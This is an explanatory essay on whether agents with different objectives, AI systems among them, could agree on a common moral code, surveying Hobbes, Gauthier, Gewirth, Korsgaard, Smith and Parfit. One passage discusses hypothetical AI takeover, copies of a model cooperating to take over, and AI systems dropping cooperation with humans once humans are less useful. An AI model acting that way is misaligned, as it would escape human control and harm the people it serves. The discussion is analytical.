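# Can agents with different objectives agree on a universal moral code?

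## What it means for different agents to share a moral code

A moral code is a set of rules that forbid some kinds of action, require others and leave an agent free to choose among the rest. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of objectives, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether one moral code could hold for everybody. This is a question for both ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. The question is harder when agents have different objectives. Such agents often gain by cooperating, but can they accept the same moral rules, and if so, why do they still disagree about the details?

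*Morality as Cooperation Part II* (DeLesley Hutchins, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a deliberately silly example of three agents in one group with different objectives and moral codes. The first wants to turn the universe into paperclips and has no moral code, so it will kill or subjugate any agent that threatens its power. The second wants profit, and its moral code is consensual trade, so it sells goods and services at prices its customers agree to. The third wants to preserve biodiversity by any means that its moral code, nonviolence, allows.

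Hutchins calls the paperclip maker evil because it is willing to kill, and a permission to kill fails once everybody has it (philosophers call this test universalization). The judgment doesn't depend on the agent's desire for paperclips, and Hutchins does not assume that a species is worth more than a paperclip. The other two agents' codes need tightening as well. A trader can corner a market, sell addictive goods or harm bystanders while trading only at agreed prices, and a non-violent conservationist can still steal or hack an election. Hutchins expects the tightening of all three codes to stop at one that gives each agent as much room for its own objective as it can have while respecting the others' pursuit of theirs. In the happy ending, the trader perhaps sells steel to the paperclip maker while the conservationist looks on helplessly. The conservationist may therefore lose much of what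 it wanted even though it has accepted the common code.

### Objective, strategy and code

An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about. A strategy specifies what the agent should do in each situation it may meet, such as buying steel when the price drops and selling when it recovers. A moral code only rules out some options and makes a few compulsory, such as paying taxes, and leaves the rest open. Hutchins compares it to a type system in programming, which rejects certain faulty programs but doesn't write any. The simplest code has no rules, which in a group amounts to anarchy.

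Agents can share a code without sharing a goal, just as two chess players accept the same rules but want opposite results. Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, built a political ideal on the same separation, in which each person pursues private aims using what he or she happens to know, limited only by "rules of just conduct" that apply to everyone. Hutchins adds a practical reason for judging actions rather than objectives, which is that agents can see what another agent does but usually not what it ultimately wants.

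The separation between objectives and codes has a limit, though. The trader's objective is compatible with many codes, but an agent that wants to turn the whole universe into paperclips cannot do so under any code that leaves the others alive. An agent whose objective was the suffering of others could not lawfully pursue it at all. A code can rule out an objective without mentioning it, by forbidding every means of reaching it.

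### Why cooperation needs rules

Hutchins assumes that the agents' choices roughly follow the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of failed cooperation. It is named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a gentler version, in which the players want different things. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, while Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap than none. Each must either keep their cap or give it to the other, with no binding agreement. Suppose a cap of the wrong colour is worth 1 to its owner and one of the right colour is worth 2. The table lists Rose's payoff first.

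| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill gives, Rose gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Bill keeps, she gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for her either way, and the same reasoning holds for Bill. So both keep, and each gets 1 when a swap would have brought each of them 2. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The swap is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by keeping instead.

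The swap is, however, the better outcome for both, so the game is positive-sum in the loose sense that Hutchins needs. Cooperation creates gains, whereas in a zero-sum game one player's gain is always another's loss. In the table, the total rises from 2 to 4. The dilemma does not depend on such totals, which may mean nothing when one agent counts paperclips and another counts species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the dilemma's conditions compare each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs. The payoffs don't have to be selfish either, so two charities with unrelated causes could end up in the bottom right corner as easily as two thieves.

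An enforced rule can change a game's equilibrium. Suppose Rose and Bill both accept that anyone who keeps a cap loses two points, and that someone reliably enforces this penalty. If Bill gives, Rose now gets 2 by giving and 1 by keeping. If he keeps, she gets 0 by giving and −1 by keeping. Giving is better in both cases, so the swap becomes the equilibrium. Game theorists usually look for equilibria among strategies. Hutchins hopes to find them among moral codes, and thinks self-interested agents could negotiate their way to one.

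### Binding, accepted, derivable

A "universal" moral code may be one that binds everyone, one that everyone accepts, or one that everyone could work out by reasoning. People easily confuse these claims, and an argument for one is seldom an argument for the others.

One way agents can share a moral code is to be bound by it. Onora O'Neill's *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes the most minimal universalism as the claim that ethical principles hold for everybody without exception, which leaves open who counts as everybody. Cicero wanted one eternal law for all nations and all times. Plato's character Meno assigned different virtues to men, women, children and slaves. Bentham extended moral standing to anything that can suffer. O'Neill also notes that a being may have rights without duties, as an infant has a claim to care but no obligations to anyone.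 Hutchins's code is universal within a group of agents who can negotiate, so a creature that cannot negotiate depends on some agent to take up its cause, as the conservationist does for the beetles.

A code can bind people who have not accepted it. *The Definition of Morality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's idea of a public system, which is a system of norms that everyone it applies to can know and can follow without being irrational. Many games are public systems, but players who lose interest can usually quit. On this view, morality is the only public system that no rational person can quit. Hutchins's agents, by contrast, accept their code voluntarily, for the benefits, and can refuse it. The rest of the group may treat those who refuse as a threat. This gives even the paperclip maker a reason to accept the code, but having that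 reason is different from being bound by the code without accepting it.

To call a moral code *derivable* is the most demanding claim. Gewirth (1972), in *Moral Rationality*, connects the objectivity of morals with judgments "on which all persons who use rational methods must agree". Acceptance is less demanding, because agents can accept the same code without agreeing on its justification. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a UNESCO conference soon after the Second World War, in an address printed in *The Range of Reason*, that a Christian and a rationalist could both affirm the rights of man while giving incompatible justifications for them. Maritain thought only his own justification was sound, but he did not see this as an obstacle to agreement. Hutchins likewise holds that agents do not need to agree about why an action is bad, provided they agree that it is. Conversely, a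 code that every fully rational person would endorse might be one that no actual society has endorsed.

In the sense that matters for cooperation, a moral code is universal if it binds all the agents in a group and they all accept it. Whether each agent could have derived the code alone is a separate, disputed question.

### Principle, weight and verdict

If the three agents settle on a code, they may have agreed on its principles but not on how much weight each one carries. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and who could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The principles of keeping promises and relieving distress both apply. Each counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by the other. Philosophers call such considerations *pro tanto*; Ross called them "prima facie duties". Hardly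 anybody would keep the appointment in this case. But if the promise were more serious and the accident less so, people who accept both principles would start to disagree about their relative weight.

Agents can also roughly agree on how much weight each duty carries and still reach different verdicts. Ross held that the duty not to injure others is stricter than the duty to help them. Two people may accept that ranking but disagree about a particular case, because they read the facts differently or because the ranking does not specify how much help would outweigh a given injury. Ross claimed certainty for the principles, but only probable opinion for verdicts on particular acts.

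In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) collected examples of people agreeing at one level and disagreeing at another. People know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Sometimes they agree on a rule for different reasons. For example, some people support protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, others for the sake of ecological stability, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein calls these agreements "incompletely theorized" and thinks law in a divided society could hardly work without them.

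*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral judgments of people and language models, and the reasons behind those judgments. In one case about a toll booth and a stolen car, people and models all rejected the same excuse. Most of the people classed the excuse as irrelevant to the duty in question, while all the models classed the case as morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. If the car were borrowed instead, the models' reason would no longer apply, but most people's reason still would. Agreement on this case is therefore weak evidence that people and models would agree on another.

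### What a moral disagreement is

Theorists agree that two people disagree morally when they have opposing moral convictions, but they disagree about what "opposing" means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021). For example, Jane might think that eating meat is wrong while Eric denies it. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, say that Jane and Eric have incompatible beliefs and cannot both be right, just as in a dispute about the age of the Earth. Non-cognitivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs. They think Jane has something closer to a dislike of meat-eating, or a desire that people stop, and that her attitude clashes with Eric's because both cannot be satisfied.

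Realists and non-cognitivists can still both accept Jane and Eric as an example of moral disagreement, along with disputes over abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment. They differ over what a moral conviction is, but most of the observable facts do not depend on the answer. A realist can grant that moral disagreements usually come with clashing desires, and a non-cognitivist can grant that they often start from conflicting factual beliefs, for instance about the effects of the death penalty. So it makes sense to ask how much moral disagreement there is, and what causes it, before settling what it is.

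Agents can have conflicting objectives without disagreeing about morality. A conservationist wants a forest left standing and a paperclip maker wants the ore underneath it, yet the two may agree completely about who is allowed to dig. The attitude account makes conflicting objectives harder to distinguish from moral disagreement because it treats moral convictions as something like desires, so its defenders have to explain which desires count as moral.

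Moral disagreement also does not prove that values differ. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues that agents with the same values can reach different conclusions because their capacity for moral reasoning is limited and they use it differently. One may consider more beings, while another traces consequences further. Such disagreement should shrink as reasoning improves. Philosophers call a moral disagreement *radical* when it would remain even if all parties were informed, impartial and reasoning well. Nobody knows how much actual moral disagreement is radical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that confident estimates are premature, partly because philosophers have not agreed on what counts as a failure of reasoning.

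### Agreement in outline, dispute in detail

Hutchins expects most agents to accept certain universal principles, such as protection from harm, but to keep disputing the details. Hutchins attributes these disputes to agents' different objectives and priorities, and to the error-prone thought experiments they use to test rules. These two causes need different remedies. Better reasoning might correct a bad thought experiment, but it would do little for a trader and a conservationist who understand each other perfectly and would each gain from a different rule on pollution. They would have to bargain. Hutchins's evidence is that humans have argued about morality for thousands of years. This shows that the disputes last but not which cause sustains them, and it is equally compatible with people starting from different moral values.

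There are four positions on how far agreement can go. Contractarians such as David Gauthier hold that agents who pursue their own objectives will bargain and agree on a common code because they all gain from having one. Hutchins takes a similar view. Rationalists such as Gewirth hold that sound reasoning leads every agent to the same morality. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025) rejects a similar idea, which it calls the "axiom of rational convergence". A more modest view holds that moralities share only a small core, chiefly some protection from harm, and vary widely beyond it. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz hold that different values lead to different moralities and that no universal code has authority over them.

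## The view that self-interested agents will negotiate a common code

Contractarianism is the view that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contractarians as sceptical that morality could rest on divine will or on an ideal of human nature. One attraction for agents with different objectives is that nobody has to give up an objective before negotiating. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) adds two more attractions in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, both taken from the economist Robert Sugden. The parties can justify the rules to every member of the society in terms that member accepts, and the need for everyone's agreement limits what they can demand of one another.

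The best-known version comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes thought people were roughly equal in ability, at least in a fight, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. This gives them equal hope of getting what they want. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Somebody who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, and the new owners face the same danger. People need not be cruel for this to happen. Most of them mainly want to survive, but each knows that the others may attack first.

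Rules against killing and stealing would leave nearly all self-interested agents better off. Hobbes argued that numbers alone would not protect them, because people who each follow their own judgment get in one another's way and lose to a few who agree. He concluded that they needed a common power to direct them and keep them in awe. His argument assumes that they start out roughly equal. Moehler, a contemporary defender of the Hobbesian approach, explicitly assumes that without social order, agents are by nature equal enough to threaten each other.

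### From vulnerable agents to a code

Hutchins replaces Hobbes's people with agents of any kind, and the sovereign with a code that the agents negotiate and enforce themselves. The premises are roughly these:

1. The agents interact, can negotiate, and selfishly pursue different objectives.
2. Agents who consistently cooperate with one another do better over time than agents who don't.
3. The benefits of cooperation are useful for almost any objective.
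4. Agents can see whether others comply with a code.
5. The group punishes or shuts out those who break it.

If all five hold, each agent has a selfish reason to accept some common code and to keep it.

The third premise matters most when objectives differ. Hutchins takes it from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as money, power, status and computing power. The most obvious benefit is protection from harm, because an agent under attack gets little done whatever its goal. Another is trade, which lets each agent specialise. Protection and trade are better examples than power and status because two agents can both become safer or richer by cooperating. Power and status are largely relative, so one agent's gain is often another's loss.

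The rules must be simple for agents to see whether others comply. Agents can announce which code they follow, and if it forbids killing, others can easily tell when someone breaks it and can refuse to do business with the offender or call the police. But Hutchins also wants the code to rule out sales based on false information, which are harder to detect because a buyer who believes the lie cannot see the violation.

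Enforcement is part of the code. A code that lets free riders take the benefits and ignore the rules is not a stable equilibrium, so Hutchins obliges every member to help detect violations and to ostracise or punish violators. An agent weighs the code as a whole, giving up the option of killing in return for protection from killers, or paying taxes in return for an orderly society. Agents may trade concessions, and some may reluctantly accept a code they dislike because staying outside would be worse for them. Their codes don't need to be identical, as long as they share a minimum that all agents keep. Hutchins expects that minimum to include freedom to pursue private objectives, bans on harming others, property rights, honesty, legal enforcement and some respect for authority.

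### Why the rules stop multiplying

Hutchins thinks the agents in the story will stop tightening their codes before they ban everything, because each new rule protects an agent from what others might do but also takes away something the agent could have done itself. The first rules give an agent much more than they take away. To use invented numbers, a ban on killing might give the trader 10 in protection and take away 1 in lost options, while a ban on theft might give 5 and take away 2. A ban on undercutting a rival's prices might give 1 and take away 4, so the trader would object to it. Rules also take resources to enforce, and agents often misjudge their effects, so Hutchins recommends the simplest adequate code, containing only rules with strong evidence behind them.

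But the agents wouldn't all want to stop adding rules at the same point. The conservationist loses nothing from a ban on logging, because it never wanted to log, so it would keep adding such bans long after the trader wanted to stop. The process stops because agents can refuse rules that burden them. Without that power, restrictions could grow well past the point where some agents lose more from them than they gain in protection. Exactly where a group would settle depends on how its members bargain, but Hutchins's premises do give every agent something to bargain for.

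### The Foole and the knave

An agent can want a code to exist, help to write it and still gain by breaking it. The classic statement of this objection is in Part I of *Leviathan*, where a character Hobbes calls the Foole says in his heart that "there is no such thing as justice". The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking one counts as injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is large enough to put him beyond other people's power.

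In 1751 David Hume described a more careful character, the "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is the best general policy and follows it except when he can profit from breaking it without doing much damage to the system he benefits from. In Hutchins's group, the knave might be a trader who supports the rule against pollution and pays for the inspectors, but empties one tank into the river on a night when nobody is watching.

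Repeated dealings remove much of the temptation to cheat. An agent that cheats a regular partner loses that partner's future cooperation, which is why simple strategies that reciprocate both cooperation and defection usually do well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The temptation remains when nobody will find out, the parties will never meet again, or cheating gains more than the whole future relationship is worth.

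Hobbes replied that covenants become valid only once a civil power is strong enough to make people keep them. He also argued that anyone who breaks faith can remain in a society only if others mistakenly let him stay, and that it is foolish to stake one's safety on other people's mistakes. This second reply works better against someone who announces the Foole's opinions than against a knave who keeps quiet about them. Hume admitted that a knave who felt no reluctance about cheating would be hard to answer, and appealed instead to peace of mind and a clear conscience, which most people value. This appeal doesn't work on the paperclip maker, because it has no conscience.

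### Gauthier's reply

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, tried to answer the Foole without relying on a sovereign or a conscience. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked which disposition an agent should have, rather than which act would benefit it most on a given occasion. A *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever benefits it most, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with those it expects to keep them too, even when it could get more by cheating. It treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would, so it is not simply a dupe.

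As Koons (1994) restates the argument in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, others are more likely to take an agent for a constrained maximizer if it is one. They will therefore offer it more chances to cooperate, and it will do better overall despite the gains it passes up. This assumes that agents can change how they make decisions and that others can tell. An early version assumed that agents could identify each other's dispositions without error. According to Uzan-Milofsky, the philosopher Derek Parfit noticed this, and Gauthier switched to the weaker assumption that agents are *translucent*, meaning that others can identify their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

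How accurately do they have to do it? Suppose agents meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma. An agent that exploits its partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate they get 2/3 each, and if both defect they get 1/3 each. Let

- *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population,
- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate, and
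- *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will mistake it for a cooperator and fall victim to it.

In all other meetings both agents defect. So each agent starts from 1/3, and we only need to add its gains and subtract its losses. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*. They then cooperate with probability *p*, which brings each an extra 1/3. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* it then loses its 1/3. On average it gets

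1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximizer does better than 1/3 only when it meets a constrained one and fools it. That happens with probability *rq* and brings an extra 2/3, so on average it gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or in other words if

***p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.**

When half the population are constrained maximizers, the right-hand side is 3, so constrained maximizers must recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers fool them. If they recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled 20% of the time, constrained maximizers get about 0.43 on average and straightforward maximizers get 0.40. If they are fooled 30% of the time, straightforward maximizers do better, with about 0.43 against 0.42.

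| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 |
| 3 in 4 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 |

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation yielded 0.9 instead of 2/3, a ratio of about 1.8 would be enough in an evenly split population. Cooperators would still generally have to be better at finding each other when there are fewer of them.

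### Agents who can hide

If an agent can hide its disposition completely, cooperators trust exploiters as often as they trust each other, so *p* can be no greater than *q*. But the ratio of *p* to *q* has to be above 2 with these payoffs even if nearly everyone cooperates, and above 1 in any prisoner's dilemma, because exploiting a partner always yields more than cooperating with one. So no number of cooperators would make it worthwhile to join them. Such an agent would gain most by passing for a constrained maximizer and cheating when it mattered, which is more or less the sensible knave's policy.

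Real agents presumably fall somewhere between perfect concealment and perfect transparency. Gauthier thought they had good reason to get better at detecting each other's dispositions, and that cooperation would benefit them more as they improved. That seems right, but exploiters have just as good a reason to get better at hiding theirs. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier describes what this skill would do without showing that people have it or how they would develop it.

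Gauthier's agents need to know what a partner is disposed to do before they deal with it. Hutchins's premise of visible compliance doesn't give them this knowledge, because it only lets agents see what others have done. A clean record is good evidence of a cooperative disposition if the agent would have behaved the same way unobserved, but poor evidence if the agent has been waiting for one theft large enough to be worth the loss of its reputation.

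It is also unclear where the first cooperators would come from. With a ratio of 5, constrained maximization benefits an agent only once more than a quarter of the population practise it, so the first few would each do better to give it up. Gauthier accepted that it would not be advantageous in "a world of Fooles". Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, finds that Gauthier's case is conditional on detection being good enough and cooperators being common enough. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, thinks the argument covers only a single newcomer to a population of simple rule-followers who do not choose their own dispositions. The calculation holds *r* fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, their choices determine *r*.

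This is a serious limit on Gauthier's answer to the Foole. A society of cooperators and a society of Fooles can both sustain themselves, and the Fooles won't start cooperating merely because it would be better for everybody. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier himself moved in this direction in the 1990s, when he came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model and that a theory of cooperation had to solve an *assurance game*, in which each party is willing to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same.

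### Shutting out the cheat

Recognising an exploiter only helps if the others can exclude it, and sometimes they can't. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. One comes to suspect a rival. He would like to keep the agreement with the honest runners and drop it with the suspected cheat, but they are all in the same race, and he either takes the drug or doesn't. The same goes for paying taxes. It is hard to keep a tax cheat off the roads or stop a ship from using a lighthouse, and building a system to exclude them could use up much of what the group had gained by cooperating.

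Agents also lose something when they exclude others. Koons considers agents who will cooperate only if they get an unfairly large share. If enough others refuse to deal with them, they no longer gain from demanding so much. But even an unfair deal may be better than no deal, so each agent would prefer to let others do the refusing. One of Koons's examples has the same payoffs as Rose and Bill's game with the caps. Refusing corresponds to giving a cap away, and giving in corresponds to keeping one. Both agents therefore give in and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both refused.

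Koons's solution is to refuse to deal with unfair partners and with anyone willing to deal with them. This changes the payoffs so that, if the other agent refuses, refusing brings 3 and giving in brings 1. Two agents who both refuse will therefore go on doing so. But if the other agent gives in, giving in brings 2 and refusing brings 0. Agents who can coordinate should choose to refuse, since each then gets 3 rather than 2, but an agent among others who give in still has no reason to be the first to refuse. Hutchins's obligation to punish has the same problem, since somebody also has to punish those who don't punish.

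### When agents have little reason to agree

The arguments of Hobbes, Gauthier and Hutchins all depend on agents needing something from one another. Hutchins accepts that agents may not need each other, and discusses several conditions under which the argument would fail.

The clearest exception is a single dominant agent, which has no use for a code because it has no one to negotiate with. An AI system that got far enough ahead might be able to prevent any rival from appearing. Hutchins thinks this unlikely, partly because several laboratories with comparable abilities are competing, and partly because one model runs as many copies with different instructions, which would have to cooperate among themselves before they could take over. The second reason is less reassuring, because copies of one model might find it far easier to cooperate with each other than with anyone else.

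Unequal power can also undermine the argument when there are many agents. Among humans, a few weaker people acting together can overcome the strongest individual, and one person can take over another's capacity to work only by hiring, persuading or frightening them. But a state that conquers its neighbour gets the land, mines and factories, and a small state such as Liechtenstein could do little to deter a determined great power. Hutchins suspects that AI systems could resemble states more than people in this respect, because their power may depend on memory and computing resources. Societies deal with the problem by limiting how much power their members can hold. The US federal government, for example, would stop Texas from invading New Mexico. But somebody has to set up such limits while the strong can still be made to accept them, and states have so far declined to give the United Nations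 its own army or the power to tax.

In both Hobbes's second reply and Gauthier's theory, the penalty is that others refuse to deal with an agent. An agent that can supply, repair and defend itself loses little from this. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns cut itself off from most foreign trade and was probably poorer for it, but it survived for more than two centuries. Hutchins applies the point to people and AI systems. AI systems gain by cooperating with people while people do useful work, such as maintaining data centres, but that reason to cooperate would disappear if the human share of the economy became small enough.

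Hutchins thinks division into groups is perhaps the most important way cooperation can fail. Agents who deal mostly with their own group have good reason to keep its rules but much less reason to extend them to outsiders, so groups may compete over what they could take from each other. Trade between groups helps, and Hutchins credits economic ties within the European Union with making another war between France and Germany unlikely. Meeting Gauthier's condition does not prevent division, because *r* is the share of cooperators among the agents one meets. In a close group, that share can be high and cooperators can be easy to recognize. Every member could then be right to become a constrained maximizer towards the others, even if the group robs its neighbours.

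## The view that reason leads every agent to the same morality

Rationalists think a group has a reason not to rob its neighbours, even if they have nothing to trade and cannot hit back. They think any agent who reasons well enough will find that reason, whatever the agent wants and however powerful it is. By Gauthier's standards, the robbers may be making no mistake. If the rationalists are right, agents with different objectives could arrive at the same morality separately, without negotiating.

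### From my agency to yours

The boldest rationalist arguments start from the mere fact that somebody acts for a reason. Gewirth set one out in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Anyone who acts must think the purpose worth achieving, if only in the sense in which a burglar thinks a burglary worth the trouble. Whatever the purpose, the agent needs freedom, which is control over its own behaviour, and well-being, which includes life and health, protection from theft and broken promises, and advantages such as education and income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* reconstructs the rest as a series of claims that each agent has to accept from its own point of view:

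1. My freedom and well-being are goods I cannot do without.
2. So I must have them.
3. So other agents should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. So all agents have a right to them.

In the last step, the agent claims the right simply because it is an agent with purposes. Every other agent can claim it for the same reason, so denying it to them would be a contradiction. Gewirth also concludes that agents must help those who cannot secure these goods themselves, when helping requires no comparable sacrifice. So the paperclip maker, which needs to keep running and to get steel, would have to respect the trader's life and property and occasionally help it.

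Bauhn, who defends the argument, acknowledges that critics have focused on the move from a self-interested claim to a moral one. The difficulty starts with the word "should" in the third step. Two people bidding for the same painting each need to outbid the other. Each can see that the other has an equally good reason to raise the bid, but neither has any reason to let the other win. Similarly, the paperclip maker can grant that the trader has every reason to protect itself and still attack it.

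Gewirth needs "should" to express more than what an agent wants from others. If I tell you that my need gives you a reason to hold back, consistency requires me to admit that your need gives me one. But an agent can want others to keep out of its way, and act to make sure they do, without thinking that they have a reason to. Such an agent never makes the claim that would commit it to respecting anyone else.

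Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian, saw that consistency would not close this gap and tried to close it another way in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a free agent's impulses cannot by themselves determine what it does, so it must act on some principle it gives itself. An egoist's principle would meet this requirement. But the agent can treat an impulse as a reason only if it sees the impulse as fitting some description under which it values itself, such as parent, citizen or trader. It needs such a description only because it is a being that acts for reasons. When it values itself under any such description, it therefore also values its own humanity, which here means roughly its capacity to act for reasons.

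To get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing the humanity of others, Korsgaard borrows from Wittgenstein, who argued that there could be no language that only its speaker could understand. She thinks reasons, like meanings, have to be shareable, so an egoist's purely private reasons would not be reasons at all. According to Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, this may be the part of her theory that critics have dismissed most brusquely. One of them, John Skorupski, objects that other people can share an egoist's reasons by understanding them and accepting that they are good reasons for the egoist. For example, I can see why you want the last seat in the lifeboat without having any reason to give it to you. Stern defends the claim that agents must value their own humanity, which is more than most critics allow, but does not try to defend the step to valuing everyone else's.

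Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments work against some agents. Anyone who demands restraint from others, and thinks they would be wrong to refuse it, has already accepted the kind of reason these arguments need. Most people have accepted it, since they complain when others cheat them and expect others to treat the complaint as a reason to act differently. An agent that only predicts what others will do and plans around them need not accept it.

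### What fully rational agents would want

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that to call an act right is roughly to say that fully rational agents would all want it done in the circumstances. Such agents have no false beliefs, know everything relevant and deliberate well, which includes making their desires coherent. Smith defines them without mentioning morality, so if they all ended up wanting the same things, reason would have led them to agree. This argument relies less than some others on showing that egoists contradict themselves.

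They would still have different tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine and treats such preferences as part of an agent's circumstances. Beer drinkers and wine drinkers can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a bar that serves good wine. Could the three agents in Hutchins's story likewise agree by treating paperclips, profit and beetles as tastes?

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show why full agreement among rational agents is difficult. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, and wants himself not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it, so his opposition is an ideal. To agree fully, rational agents would have to share their ideals and agree about which of their preferences are tastes. If the conservationist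 thinks beetles would matter even if it stopped caring about them, the paperclip maker would have to think so too. A universal moral code requires much less agreement, and Sobel points out that Smith could have claimed only that rational agents would agree about right and wrong.

Even with that limit, the agreement has to be unanimous. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes this point with Gilbert Harman's example of the "successful criminal", who is well informed and clear-headed and sees no reason to stop. If one such person could exist, fully rational agents would not all want the same thing, and on Smith's account no act would be right. Smith originally replied that the criminal is intellectually arrogant for trusting his own opinion over everyone else's.

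Smith (2024) no longer thinks this is good enough. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments and revise their own views until those views are coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. At most one of them can be reasoning from good premises, but we cannot tell which without already knowing what fully rational agents would want. The charge of arrogance has the same flaw. Even if all actual people agreed, their agreement might be an accident of what human beings are like. Smith needed every *possible* rational agent to agree, and he now calls his attempt to show this "a failure".

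Smith's replacement argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite is one that feeds successfully off its host, and an ideal agent is one that reliably does what it has most reason to do. Other agents can get in its way, and so can its own future self, whose desires may conflict with its present ones. Smith concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities that agency requires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He now claims only that every ideal agent must share these two desires. That is far less than he hoped for in 1994, but it is close to the minimum that Hutchins expects agents to reach by bargaining.

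Hume's knave would notice that other agents' restraint protects the paperclip maker, while its own restraint mostly protects them. Smith deals with this problem by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, whose reliability also counts. But this does not explain why the paperclip maker should want to be ideal in that sense. A tapeworm does nothing wrong by being a poor parasite. The argument also depends heavily on this being the best account of an ideal agent, which Smith leaves to another occasion to show.

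### Three theories and one set of principles

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, looked for agreement among three moral theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Parfit (2002) developed the argument in a series of lectures that became the core of his book *On What Matters* (2011). Kantians say that we should act on principles everyone could will. Contractualists such as Thomas Scanlon say that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. (Scanlon's parties are looking for principles they can justify to one another, whereas Gauthier's are looking for a good deal.) Rule consequentialists say that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argues that the best versions of all three agree about which acts are wrong (summarised in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*).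 He called the combined view the Triple Theory.

A rescue case shows how the argument works. A boat has time to reach either one person on one rock or five people on another, and all six are choosing a rule for everyone to accept. The person who is alone has a strong personal reason to choose a rule that would save her, and a strong impartial reason to choose one that would save more people. Parfit thinks neither reason clearly defeats the other, so she could rationally choose either rule. The five have both kinds of reason to reject a rule that saves her instead of them, so the only rule all six could rationally choose is to save the five. That satisfies the Kantian, and because this rule also makes things go best, it satisfies the rule consequentialist. Nobody could reasonably reject it, since the objections to any other rule are stronger than her objection to this one.

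Parfit had to alter the theories to get this result. Kant tested an agent's maxim, meaning the policy behind the act. But a complete egoist who pays his debts to protect his reputation acts on a policy that nobody could will for everyone, yet paying them is not wrong. So Parfit drops maxims from the test. In *Responses* (2017), he compares this to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew. He also asks Scanlon to give up two restrictions on reasonable objections, which in effect prevent people from adding their complaints together and from appealing to impartial considerations. If people could not add their complaints together, the five people on the rock would have no stronger objection than one person would. The agreement is thus between theories "suitably interpreted", as McNaughton and Rawling put it in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*. A Kantian or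 contractualist may feel that the interpretation removes what made the theory attractive.

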